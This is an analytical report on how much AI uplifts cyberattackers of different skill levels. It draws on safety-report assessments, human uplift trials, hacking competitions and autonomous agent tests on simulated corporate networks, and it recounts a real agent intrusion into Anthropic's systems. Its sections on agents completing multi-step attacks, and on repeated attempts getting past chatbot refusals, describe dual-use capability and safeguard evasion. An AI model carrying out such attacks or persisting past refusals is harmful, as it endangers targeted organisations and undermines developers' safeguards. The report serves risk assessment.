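# How much general-purpose AI helps cyberattackers of different skill levels

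## The question and the International AI Safety Report's changing answer

General-purpose AI means models that can do many kinds of work, such as answering questions, drafting text and writing computer code. Cyberattacks are attempts to break into computer systems, usually to steal data, extort money or cause damage. Much of an attacker's work is programming, which includes reading code, finding mistakes in it and writing more code to exploit them, so a model that helps programmers can probably help attackers too. At the start of 2025, it was unclear how much AI helped attackers and whether it mostly helped beginners, skilled criminals or groups working for governments.

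The International AI Safety Report is the closest thing to an international scientific answer. Governments set up the series after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Independent experts write it under Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and around 30 countries nominate advisers. The report assessed the danger of cyberattacks in January 2025, October 2025 and February 2026, and its answer changed each time.

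### What it means to help an attacker

Uplift is how much access to AI improves an attacker's results compared with what the same attacker could do without it. This comparison is hard to make because an attacker without AI still has search engines, hacking forums and ready-made tools. A criminal who consulted a chatbot before breaking into a company might well have broken in anyway. Evidence that attackers use AI shows that they find it convenient, but it doesn't establish that AI improves their results.

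Attackers vary widely in what they can do unaided. A novice, also called a "script kiddie", has little or no training in attacking computer systems. The next level up is people with a technical background but no real practice at breaking into systems, followed by skilled criminals who do it for a living. A state-backed group works for or with a government and has trained staff, money and time. Such a group might gain little from AI because its staff already know most of what a chatbot could explain, or it might gain a lot because they can spot a bad answer and put a good one to use.

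How much AI helps an attacker also depends on the type of AI. A chatbot gives advice that a person must carry out, while an agent runs commands and corrects its own errors with little human input. Novices may be unable to follow a chatbot's advice even when it is good, and an agent makes this less of an obstacle.

Even with perfect data, "who gains most" depends on the measure. Suppose researchers ask people to break into a practice target, with and without AI, and get these invented results:

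| Attacker | Success without AI | Success with AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 5% | 20% | 15 percentage points | 4 times |
| Expert | 60% | 80% | 20 percentage points | 1.33 times |

Absolute uplift is the difference between the success rates with and without AI, and by that measure the expert gains more. Relative uplift is the ratio between them, and by that measure the novice gains much more. The ratio favours beginners because someone who already succeeds 60% of the time can't improve by more than a factor of 1.67, however good the AI is, while someone who starts at 1% can improve by up to a factor of 100. The expert gains more if uplift is measured by the reduction in failures, since AI halves the expert's failures, from 40% to 20%, but only reduces the novice's from 95% to 80%.

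The number of attackers also matters. If 1,000 novices and 50 experts each make one attempt at the success rates in the table, AI adds 150 successful attacks by novices and 10 by experts. The experts still account for most of the added harm if each of their successful attacks does more than 15 times as much damage as a novice's.

A success rate can also hide which kind of change AI is causing, and evidence for one kind is not evidence for the others. AI might let more people carry out attacks. It might let existing attackers work faster, which need not change the success rate. A gang that breaks into four companies a month instead of two has twice as many victims without gaining any new skills. Or AI might make possible attacks that nobody could manage before, which a trial can detect only on tasks where experts fail without AI.

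### January 2025: help with single steps

The first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) called the risk from attackers' use of AI "growing but currently limited". State-backed groups had reportedly used AI for fairly mundane jobs, such as translating technical papers, analysing publicly known vulnerabilities and fixing scripts. They had also used it to develop ways for malware to evade detection.

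The claim about beginners was only that AI reduced the knowledge an attacker needs for individual steps of the attack chain, the sequence of stages in an attack. In Bengio's typical case, the attacker studies the target for weaknesses and gets in with phishing, meaning messages that trick somebody into giving access. The attacker then gains wider privileges inside the system and moves across the network. Finally, the attacker steals data or releases ransomware, which locks the victim's files until the victim pays.

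The word "individual" matters because an attacker has to get through every stage. Suppose a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each of five independent stages, and so completes about 3% of attacks. If AI raises the chance at one stage to 90%, the novice completes about 6%. If it raises the chance at all five to 90%, the novice completes 59%. AI can therefore help with single stages and still leave nearly all novices stuck at another.

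That fits the other half of Bengio's judgement, that expert knowledge remained essential. AI could speed up the reading of public information, but this did not automatically make the reader an expert. Specialists still had to supply a good deal of their own knowledge to exploit vulnerabilities with AI's help, and Bengio saw no change on this point since the interim report of May 2024.

The evidence behind this came from 2024 models, mostly working without human help. A common test was the capture-the-flag challenge, an exercise in which people or AI systems break into a prepared target to find hidden text. Without guidance, models could not solve any challenge that had taken the best human teams more than 11 minutes. No published system had broken into a real network on its own. These results were already becoming outdated when the report came out. The writers had stopped work on 5 December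 2024, and Bengio added a note about OpenAI's new o3 model, asking readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since.

In the list of evidence gaps, Bengio called for research into people and AI attacking together, and observed that models often produced near misses that a person with moderate experience could easily fix. Benchmarks usually score a near miss as a failure. If near misses were common, tests of AI working alone understated the danger, and by different amounts for different people. A novice may not be able to see what went wrong, while an expert can see it but might have managed without the AI. On this reasoning, the people helped most by 2024's models would be those with some technical background but no great expertise. That is only a guess, and checking it would require a trial with participants at several skill levels.

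### October 2025: people and AI together

*AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, by Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, explains why the report's writers published an update before a full year had passed. One reason was a study in which leading models had to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software by writing a working exploit at the first attempt. Their success rate rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025. Models also found more confirmed, previously unknown vulnerabilities, with the count rising from seven for GPT-4.1 to 22 for GPT-5. These tests involved no human attackers, so they can't show who benefits.

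The 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) described human-AI collaboration as "the primary near-term threat". In January, the same subject had been a gap in the evidence. The update argues by elimination, though a reader could easily assume that someone had since filled the gap. AI systems still had significant weaknesses at carrying out a whole attack without human guidance, so the danger had to come from people using them. This reasoning is sensible enough, but it doesn't specify which people pose the danger.

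The International AI Safety Report cited a forecast by the UK National Cyber Security Centre that AI would almost certainly make attacks more effective and efficient by 2027. It also cited a finding by Europol, the EU's police agency, that malicious language models were becoming more common on both the ordinary and the dark web, lowering the barrier to entry for criminals. Greater efficiency mostly helps people who already carry out attacks, while a lower barrier helps newcomers. Neither citation includes a measured effect, and the existence of criminal chatbots doesn't establish that their users get any further than they would have with older tools.

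The update also reported that the time defenders have to fix a flaw after its disclosure had in some cases shrunk to days, and Bengio and colleagues expected it to shrink further. An attacker who can already turn a published flaw into a working attack would benefit immediately. It is less clear that a novice would, unless the AI writes the attack.

The report's summary went further and described AI capabilities as "uplifting" cyber threats. Showing uplift in the strict sense would require comparing attackers who have AI with the same attackers without it, and the discussion of cyberattacks that follows contains no such comparison.

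### February 2026: strong evidence of use, weak evidence of effect

In the second full edition, which covers research published before December 2025, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found "strong evidence" that criminal groups and state-backed attackers actively use AI in their operations. They left open whether AI had increased the overall scale and severity of attacks. That is a separate question, so leaving it open is not a retreat from October's tone. Records show that attackers use AI, but they don't show its effect, because nobody can observe what the same attackers would have done without it. A rise in recorded attacks may also just mean that defenders got better at detecting them.

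The International AI Safety Report is not entirely consistent about this. Later in the same section, it states that AI is contributing to observed increases in the speed and scale of attacks, and that only its exact impact on their frequency is unknown. The summary's more cautious wording fits the evidence better, which consists largely of incident reports and threat intelligence. Much of this comes from AI companies describing misuse of their own products. These companies can't see attackers who download an open-weight model (one whose internal parameters are public) and run it on their own machines.

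The part of the report that bears most directly on skill is a table in which Bengio and colleagues set trends in several kinds of threat between 2024 and 2025 beside AI's probable share in them. They considered AI very likely to have contributed to the growth in phishing and deepfakes. For the more technical kinds of attack they were much less sure:

| Threat | Trend, 2024 to 2025 | Judgement on AI's part |
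|---|---|---|
| Theft of data and credentials | Up; industry sources counted 87% more ransomware or other destructive attacks and 23% more attempts at credential theft | Limited, and probably secondary to other factors, though some attackers would be unlikely to attack without AI |
| Developing attacks and turning flaws into weapons | Up, with attackers exploiting newly published flaws more quickly | Some contribution, probably secondary; unclear whether AI carried attackers to substantial attacks beyond their own level |

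These two judgements seem to conflict. If some people would not have attacked without AI, then AI has added attackers. Yet the Report could not determine whether AI had taken anyone past their own level of sophistication. Both can be true if the new attackers launch fairly simple attacks, or if they could have learned to do the same thing with a few months of effort but would never have bothered. Helping someone who couldn't otherwise attack is a very different kind of uplift from helping someone who could but wouldn't have, and incident reports rarely reveal which occurred.

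The International AI Safety Report's discussion of underground markets has a similar problem. It describes sellers offering pre-packaged AI tools and AI-generated ransomware, and it treats these products as lowering the skill threshold, which they probably do. But for a novice, they should be compared with the ready-made attack software that criminals could already buy, and the report does not estimate how much better the AI versions are.

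The finding is firmer for attackers who were already competent. AI had so far mostly accelerated or scaled up existing methods and had not created new kinds of attack. People still normally set the strategy, broke complex operations into manageable pieces and stepped in when the AI went wrong, while the AI handled jobs such as writing code and identifying targets. Without human help, the systems of 2025 ran irrelevant commands, lost track of where they were in an attack and failed to recover from simple errors. People made the critical decisions even in the most automated case on record, an intrusion that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025.

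That division of labour ought to favour the skilled, because it takes knowledge to break an operation into pieces and to notice when the AI has gone off track. But Bengio and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they don't have the data to support it. Their section on cyberattacks describes no controlled trial that compares people at different skill levels. The report defines "uplift studies" in its section on biological and chemical weapons, as studies that compare how well people do a task with an AI system and with some baseline, such as the internet alone. Weapons researchers often use harmless stand-in tasks because of treaties and concerns about dangerous information. Hacking is easier to study, because researchers can build a practice network and let people break into it without hurting anyone.

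### Since February 2026

The series does not appear to have covered cyberattacks again since then. Its other recent publication, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, came out in November 2025, before the full edition, and covered technical safeguards and risk management. So the series' latest assessment is based on AI systems from 2025 and earlier.

Officials have since used stronger language. In June 2026, the security agencies of the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada and New Zealand warned that advanced AI could outpace established cybersecurity practice within months, according to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026). They said that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" and makes attacks faster and more complex, which are different kinds of uplift. In late October, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) described in *AISN #84* an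 unusually high number of serious cyber risks and incidents over a few weeks, and attributed them to AI that finds vulnerabilities and helps hackers exploit them.

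## Experiments and competitions with human participants

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people AI, withhold it from others and set both groups the same targets. In a randomised controlled trial, participants are randomly assigned to the two groups. The groups then have similar skills on average, so a large enough difference in their results probably comes from the AI.

### The RAND trial

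RAND, an American research organisation, ran such a trial for the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 157 people who took part between September 2025 and January 2026. About half could use 2025 chatbots, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some participants were novices, and the others had a technical background and in some cases knew a little about security. Participants had eight hours, according to a follow-up, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026).

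Participants attempted three attack chains, which covered network operations, weaknesses in operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. The difference between these gains was probably even larger relative to each group's completion rate without AI.

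Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The chatbots of 2025 were therefore not enough for ordinary people to complete a difficult attack in eight hours. But when nearly everyone fails, completion rates can't be used to tell which group AI helped more, so only one chain allows that comparison.

Even there the evidence is weak. Aguirre and colleagues found that their estimates of uplift were generally not statistically significant, meaning that differences of that size could fairly easily arise by chance. The groups were small. If the 157 people were split evenly by skill level and by whether they had AI, each group would have about 40 people. If, for example, 30% of 40 novices finished without AI and 48% of another 40 finished with it, the 18-point gap would be a difference of about seven people.

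The standard error shows how much such a gap tends to vary by chance. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, in groups of n₁ and n₂ people, the formula is:

standard error = √[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ]

Here this gives √(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.48 × 0.52/40), which is about 0.107, or 10.7 percentage points. A 95% interval extends roughly 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from −3 to 39 points. Zero lies inside it, so the result is insignificant, but so does a very large benefit. The table adds invented rates for technical participants:

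| | Without AI | With AI | Uplift | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 30% | 48% | 18 points | 10.7 | −3 to 39 |
| Technical participants | 60% | 65% | 5 points | 10.8 | −16 to 26 |
| Difference between the uplifts | | | 13 points | 15.2 | −17 to 43 |

The bottom row matters most for judging who gains more, but it is the least certain because it combines the random error of all four groups. With these success rates, a trial would need around 1,700 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-point difference between the uplifts. Aguirre and colleagues call their result "limited evidence" of higher uplift among novices, which seems about right.

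The pattern was similar for speed. Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, though these results were also not statistically significant. The comparison leaves out everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker novices finish, then the AI group's finishers included slower people than the other group's, and the speedup for an individual novice could be larger than 2.2 times.

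AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in which AI gives people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue but does much less to improve their work on later tasks. This could lead people to attempt attacks they wouldn't otherwise have tried, though it helps them little if they then get stuck at a later stage.

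Safeguards also hindered participants with AI. Half of them had a model refuse to answer, and 40% of those people (about a fifth of everyone with AI) needed three or more follow-up messages. The trial therefore measured the effect of commercial chatbots with their safeguards on, and an attacker using a model without safeguards might have gained more.

### Whether AI narrows the skill gap

Aguirre and colleagues connect the novices' larger gain with "skill-levelling", an effect seen in other research, where AI helps weaker performers more than strong ones and so narrows the gap between them. Although beginners in hacking have the most to gain from a chatbot's help, they are also the least able to notice when it gives a bad answer.

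Both effects appeared in a four-person experiment in June 2023. DFRLab's *Hacking with AI* (2024), from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, describes how the participants played online hacking games using either GPT-3.5 or Google Search. Three of them had no coding experience. The chatbot supplied basic commands for searching a remote computer well. On a harder task, it returned a reversed string with 25 of 30 characters in the right place, including those at the beginning and end, so the error was easy to miss. One participant spent more than an hour on a wrong approach because the chatbot gave an incorrect value.

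Meta ran a larger trial a year later. Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024), in *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, gave 62 employees an hour to attack a practice target without AI, then an hour to attack a similar target with Meta's Llama 3 405B chatbot. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest were technical people from outside security, closer to RAND's technical participants than to its novices. With AI, the less experienced group completed 22% more phases of the attack and the experts completed 6% fewer, but neither change was statistically significant. The results are also hard to interpret because everybody used AI second, so the less experienced group may have improved because of what they learned in the first hour.

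*Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, provides the clearest evidence that AI helps real beginners. In the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at eight attack tasks, with either code written by mid-2025 models or only the internet. Participants with the AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average, which doesn't necessarily mean they completed more attacks. The 95% interval, from 0.16 to 1.71 steps, excludes zero but ranges from a barely noticeable benefit to a substantial one.

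Che and colleagues also analysed the same data by comparing the groups within each task and combining the eight results. This gave a 59% chance that a randomly chosen attempt with AI code would beat one without it, where 50% would mean no difference. The interval ran from 46% to 72%, so the result was not significant, which they attributed to having only eight tasks. But the group with AI code completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks, which would happen only about 4% of the time if each task were a coin toss.

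The weaker performers gained most. Among people who worked in both settings, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of their gap to the top performers. Some of this could be regression to the mean, because a few of the people who did badly without AI will have been unlucky and will tend to do better next time whatever help they get. Since all the participants were novices, the experiment can't show whether novices gain more than experts.

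The best experiment for that comparison is on reverse engineering, which means working out what a program does without its source code. Attackers do this to find flaws. *Decompiling the Synergy* (Basque, Doria and colleagues, 2026) recruited 24 novices and 24 experts. Each participant examined two small programs and had AI help with one of them, chosen at random. The sessions took place in 2024 and 2025, with models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers scored each written explanation out of 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent to get a rate of understanding.

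Novices' average rate rose from 0.04 to 0.07 points per minute with AI, an improvement of about 98% when calculated from unrounded rates. In another passage, Basque and colleagues give the novices' unaided rate as 0.06, which would make the gain far smaller. This is probably a slip, since 0.06 is close to the average of the aided and unaided rates. Experts' rate barely changed with AI, although they had plenty of room to improve, averaging only 4.79 out of 8 without it.

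Basque and colleagues conclude that AI brought novices up to the experts' level. They found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts, but this doesn't show that the two were equal, because a study with 24 people in each group could miss a real difference. The novices also reported an average of two years of reverse-engineering experience, far more than a script kiddie has, so the result may apply more to people with technical backgrounds than to unskilled attackers.

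Individual results with AI also varied very widely around the average. Of the ten best performers with AI, five were novices and five were experts, but of the ten worst, nine were novices. The two groups of ten used AI about equally often. Asking AI to look for vulnerabilities was associated with lower scores, and three participants reported a nonexistent memory error in one of the programs because the AI had suggested it. They had spent more than three times as long as average on the relevant code. Attackers usually reverse engineer software to find flaws, so models of that generation were weakest at the part of the job most valuable to attackers.

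### Competitions

Competitions involve more people and more realistic pressure than experiments, but organisers usually can't control who uses AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) studied 41 participants, nearly all university students, who had an AI assistant during a 24-hour capture-the-flag event. There was no comparison group without AI, so the study can't measure how much the assistant helped. More expert users wrote detailed prompts, while less skilled users often wrote vague ones or repeated a request, hoping to eventually get a correct answer.

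Knowing how to use AI could make up for knowing little about security. Participants with low security expertise but a lot of AI experience got competitive scores, while those with intermediate security expertise and little AI experience solved few challenges. These subgroups are small, and only three of the 41 participants counted as security experts. Basque and colleagues, by contrast, found no link between AI experience and performance. The difference may come from their software, in which participants mostly right-clicked on code and chose from a menu of ready-made prompts. They used the free chat box for only 75 of 1,517 requests. If so, a well-designed tool can make up for a lack of prompting skill. Agents can too, since they write their own prompts, and the best agent that Tang and colleagues ran on the same challenges would have finished second among the teams.

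A much larger competition seems at first to point the other way, with elite teams gaining most from AI. In November 2025, Hack The Box, a company that sells cybersecurity training, held a three-day event with 36 challenges. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, compares 120 teams that used AI agents under human supervision with 958 teams that did not. The result depends on whether one looks at speed or at the number of challenges solved:

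| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human-only teams | AI teams' speed relative to human-only teams |
|---|---|---|
| All teams | 3.2 times | 1.4 times |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 2.9 times |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 4.1 times |

Elite teams had the largest advantage in speed and the smallest in solve rate. Hack The Box added in its press release that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower, often because they got stuck in unproductive loops, but that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve more challenges. These results fit the idea of skill-levelling better than the headline about elite teams would suggest.

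But none of these ratios measures uplift, because teams chose whether to use AI. People who can connect an agent to a hacking competition and supervise it for three days are probably better programmers than the average entrant. Among teams that attempted a challenge, 73.3% of the AI teams solved at least one, compared with 46% of the human-only teams. Some of that gap surely reflects casual entrants who tried a challenge and gave up.

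The "elite" label is also a problem because Hack The Box sorted teams by their rank in the competition, and a mediocre team with an excellent agent could rank very highly. The top 5% were therefore not selected for prior expertise, and their results can't show what AI does for experts. The group is also small, with only six of 120 teams if the company ranked the AI teams separately.

The 3.2 figure also depends on the method of averaging. Hack The Box calculated a ratio for each challenge and then averaged the ratios, which can give great weight to challenges that very few human-only teams solved. Suppose 40% of AI teams and 20% of human-only teams solve one challenge, while 4% of AI teams and 0.5% of human-only teams solve another. The ratios are 2 and 8, so their average is 5, although AI teams solve only about twice as many challenges per team. Among teams that solved at least one challenge,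 the company reports solve rates of 27% for AI teams and 16% for human-only teams, a ratio of about 1.7.

Hack The Box has a commercial interest in how people read these results, because it advises security managers to retrain their junior staff and teach them to direct agents, and it sells that kind of training. This is no reason to think that the data are false, and the company does report that the top human team solved all 36 challenges while the top AI team solved 32. But it may explain why the company put "4.1x faster for elite teams" on the cover without mentioning that these teams had the smallest lead in solving challenges.

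### What uplift trials miss

The measured benefit of AI depends as much on the control group as on the AI itself. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets the baseline at what people can already do with conventional tools. A control group with only a search engine falls short of that baseline, so the trial will overstate what AI adds. Trials can also understate it, because AI is now part of so many everyday products that researchers struggle to keep the control group from using it.

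Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, heard about similar problems from 16 people who had run uplift studies in various fields. The 16 studies they discussed had a median of 110 participants, fewer than the RAND trial, whose groups were already too small to separate novices from technical participants. A company may also update its model during a trial, so that participants use different systems. The researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons. If the withheld studies are the ones with alarming results, published evidence will make AI look less helpful to attackers than it is.

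Short sessions could bias the results in either direction. Meta's volunteers had one hour with AI, and participants in the reverse-engineering experiment typically spent a little over an hour on each program, but a criminal can spend weeks on a target. In that time, someone without AI might learn what a chatbot would have told them, which would shrink the uplift. They might also give up sooner than someone with AI, which would increase it.

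The trials provide the least evidence about the most capable attackers. RAND's trial had no expert group, and the two experiments that included experts used models from 2024 or earlier. None of these studies included anything like a state-backed group, whose members can consult colleagues, use private tools and prepare for months. An expert working alone for an hour with an unfamiliar chatbot is a poor substitute for such a group. The lack of significant gains among experts in 2024 is therefore weak evidence about state-backed groups in 2026.

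Models also change faster than researchers can publish, so results quickly go out of date. In June 2026, a month after the RAND trial came out, Sperisen and colleagues reported that an agent had solved the trial's challenges in under an hour each, including those that almost no participant had finished. For *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave the reverse-engineering tasks to nine models working alone. The best three, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, did about as well as the top human analysts at understanding the programs.

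Repeating the earlier trials with agents wouldn't show which skill level gains most from them. If an agent can finish the whole task, everyone who has one will score near 100%, so the people who started with the lowest scores will necessarily gain the most. To find out what experts can do with the same agent, researchers would need tasks that the agent can't finish by itself.

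## Tests of AI agents working alone, and risk estimates built on them

Anybody who can start an agent gets whatever it can do by itself. Suppose a person succeeds at an attack with probability p, and an agent working alone succeeds with probability a. If the person tries both ways and the two results are independent, then:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − a)

uplift = a(1 − p)

If an agent succeeds 60% of the time, a novice's success rate rises from 5% to 62%, a gain of 57 percentage points, while an expert's rises from 60% to 84%, a gain of 24. The novice's result then depends almost entirely on the agent. An expert might supervise the agent better, but even if this raised the agent's success rate to 90%, the expert would gain only 36 points.

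The advantage reverses on attacks that the agent can't finish alone. For these attacks, *a* is zero, so the novice gains nothing, and only someone who can supply the missing step benefits. Who benefits more therefore depends heavily on which attacks agents can complete alone.

### RAND's re-test of its human trial

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, solved the RAND trial's challenges in under an hour each, running the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models. Anyone could buy access to both models, and Sperisen and colleagues report that solving all the challenges cost less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the human operators did little except deal with hung processes.

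This was a re-test of the tasks rather than a new human trial, with no control group or novices. Two of the researchers had worked on the original trial. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code could now solve the challenges. That is probably right, though a real beginner might not notice that a process had hung. The models were both newer than the trial's chatbots and able to run commands themselves, so the re-test can't show how much each change contributed.

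In one case, a model found and used progress that a different model had already made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues consider this a danger because an agent could likewise exploit a system whose owners had only partly cleaned up after an earlier intrusion. The other model's progress also made at least one run easier than the task the human participants faced.

### Longer attacks on simulated networks

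A cyber range, a simulated network for practising multi-step attacks, is a harder test than a set of separate challenges. The agent has to keep track of what it has found, and one unsolved step can block everything after it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a range called The Last Ones, where the task is a 32-step attack on a corporate network.

AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With a budget of 10 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 attack steps, and the much newer Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. Novices could also use larger budgets, since buying more tokens takes money but no technical skill.

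If the 59% gain was for Opus 4.6, its average would rise from 9.8 steps to 15.6, which matches the 16 steps that Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* gives for that model. AISI found that the relationship was log-linear, so each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of steps, here roughly six. At that rate, Opus 4.6 would have needed tens of billions of tokens to average all 32 steps.

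A better model made that unnecessary within a couple of months. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, a newer version had finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The newer Mythos also completed a seven-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. None of the seven earlier models had completed more than three of those steps.

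Ten attempts are too few to rank these models. If an agent succeeds in 6 out of 10 attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. For 3 out of 10, the range is 7% to 65%. But even a 30% success rate is dangerous if the target doesn't react, because the attacker can run the agent again. With five independent attempts at 30%, the chance that at least one works is 83%.

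AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for The Last Ones, and Blockport gives a later figure of about 20 hours. Mythos Preview therefore mainly saves an expert a few days of work, while it gets a novice through a network they couldn't otherwise have completed. However, the network was an easy one, and AISI concluded from the April result that the model could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access to them.

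### Zero Energy

AISI's next test had stronger defences. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range without the deliberately planted route that The Last Ones had. It imitates the network of a firm doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, as Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports. All three models that AISI tested came from OpenAI:

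| Model | Runs that solved the range | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Most headlines reported GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. A typical run took about three times as long and cost about three times as much, which is still very cheap.

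Twelve successes out of twelve are good evidence that the model can reliably beat this network. They don't give a success rate across different networks, because one weakness in the design would help every run. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes such a weakness in Zero Energy, a misconfiguration that gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had planned. The models still had no login credentials, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after gaining a first foothold. AISI plans to run separate tests starting from outside and inside the network.

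Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. The results also support OpenAI's decision to place the models at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level by devising and executing a novel attack on a hardened target "given only a high level desired goal", which would make the operator's skill matter much less.

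NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) came out the same day. The agency told organisations to reassess their risks, but it did not consider the result proof that AI could "reliably compromise any hardened organisation today", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The NCSC thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British company networks, particularly those that fall short of basic security standards. It expected such attacks to be detectable.

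### Targets that nobody is watching

These ranges can't test whether a target's owners would detect an attack. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no active defender, meaning a person or system that watches the target and tries to stop the attack. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no real users. AISI therefore draws no conclusions about whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause damage on a live network.

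An active defender makes repeated attempts much less useful. Suppose an agent succeeds in 30% of runs, and each failed run carries a 50% chance that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The chance of ever succeeding is then 0.30/(1 − 0.70 × 0.50), or about 46%. Without an active defender, an attacker with unlimited attempts would eventually succeed. Skilled attackers are also more likely to know which actions set off alarms, so tests without active defenders probably exaggerate novices' abilities more than experts'.

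Tests on real software also show that agents have limits. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63% of easy challenges, 30% of medium ones and 39% of hard ones, but none at the "elite" level. The higher score on hard challenges than on medium ones suggests that what is difficult for people isn't quite what is difficult for the model. Irregular also has a separate set of 22 smaller tasks, including some on evading detection. GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of them at least once, but an attacker facing an active defender may not get several tries. The elite challenges would suit a trial of experts working with the agent, since it can't solve them alone.

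Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

In October 2026, AI agents entered the business systems of Anthropic, which was watching for intruders. The agents belonged to Cathedral, a startup that sells AI security tools and was founded by former members of DOGE, the US government's cost-cutting office. They got in through other companies' software in under 12 hours, according to Abdullahi (2026), *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026) reports that the exposed data included meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages.

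Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached its models' weights or customers' conversations with Claude. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese account that draws on The Washington Post, Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. If so, the 12-hour figure leaves out those days of failed attempts.

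Cathedral called the intrusion a warning to American companies that ordinary business software could expose even the most advanced organisations. Anthropic accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully disclosing what it had done, and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to look for flaws. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief of another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's report at the Post's request and thought that the problem was real and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

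Cathedral sells products and Anthropic has a reputation to protect, but both agree that the agents got in. Detection limited the intrusion but didn't prevent it. However, the case is evidence only about professionals. Neither company's account establishes how much Cathedral's staff guided the agents, or whether the same people would have found the route without them.

### Who can use the strongest agents

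AISI tested the Astra models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so an ordinary customer can't get the performance it measured just by buying access. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests where people try to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. Vetted defenders can get versions that refuse less, such as GPT-5.6-Cyber, described in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

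A 91.5% refusal rate offers less protection if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. But a long attack requires the model to comply with many requests, and repeated attempts may get the account banned.

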